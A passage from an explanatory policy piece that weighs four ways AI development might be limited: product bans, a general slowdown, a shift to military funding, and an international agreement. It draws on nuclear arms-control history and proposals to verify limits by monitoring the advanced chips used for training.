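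| Effort shifted to the military | Civilian demand falls, Congress pays, and enough researchers and suppliers take government work | Continues with public money, probably on a smaller scale |
| Both limited by agreement | Rival governments each prefer a limit and can check that the other is keeping it | Limited along with civilian AI |

Product limits alone are closest to what American states have done so far, and they are the easiest to pass. A legislature can ban AI therapy without affecting the companies' main business or provoking a fight over national security. This outcome could last while opponents mostly object to particular uses.

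Both civilian and military AI would slow down if data center limits became strict nationwide or California's proposals became law in a strong form. California matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. But because the military depends on these companies, they can argue that any limit on training weakens the armed forces, an argument American utilities never had. Trump would probably agree. After OpenAI's September pause, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported. An investment slump could also slow both programs, even without new laws.

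A shift to the military would probably need such a slump to come first, because the government can't easily hire researchers or buy computers while private companies are outbidding it. Even then, Washington might prefer to rescue the civilian industry. If China's companies kept selling to the public and reinvesting the money, an American program funded only by taxes could fall behind. Washington would therefore have a strong military reason to rescue AI companies, though it had little military reason to rescue the reactor industry in the 1970s. Offering existing companies loans or guaranteed orders would also be quicker than setting up a new state laboratory.

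An agreement between states is the only one of the four outcomes that deliberately limits military AI. Hatz's review gives some idea of what it would take. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. A study in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, finds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They consider a similar bargain on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

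Verification would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. AI models are software, so satellites can't count them. Several authors in Hatz's review therefore suggest monitoring the advanced chips that training requires, much as inspectors track uranium and plutonium. One of them, Baker, thinks this could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before. Others point out that chips give off no radiation and that anyone who steals a finished model can copy it.

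Counting chips would also affect both civilian and military work, because they use the same chips. A treaty that spared commercial AI would need a way to tell civilian work from military work. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on verification technology before anyone needs it. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, they agreed to share information about AI's dangers but set no limits that either side would have to verify.
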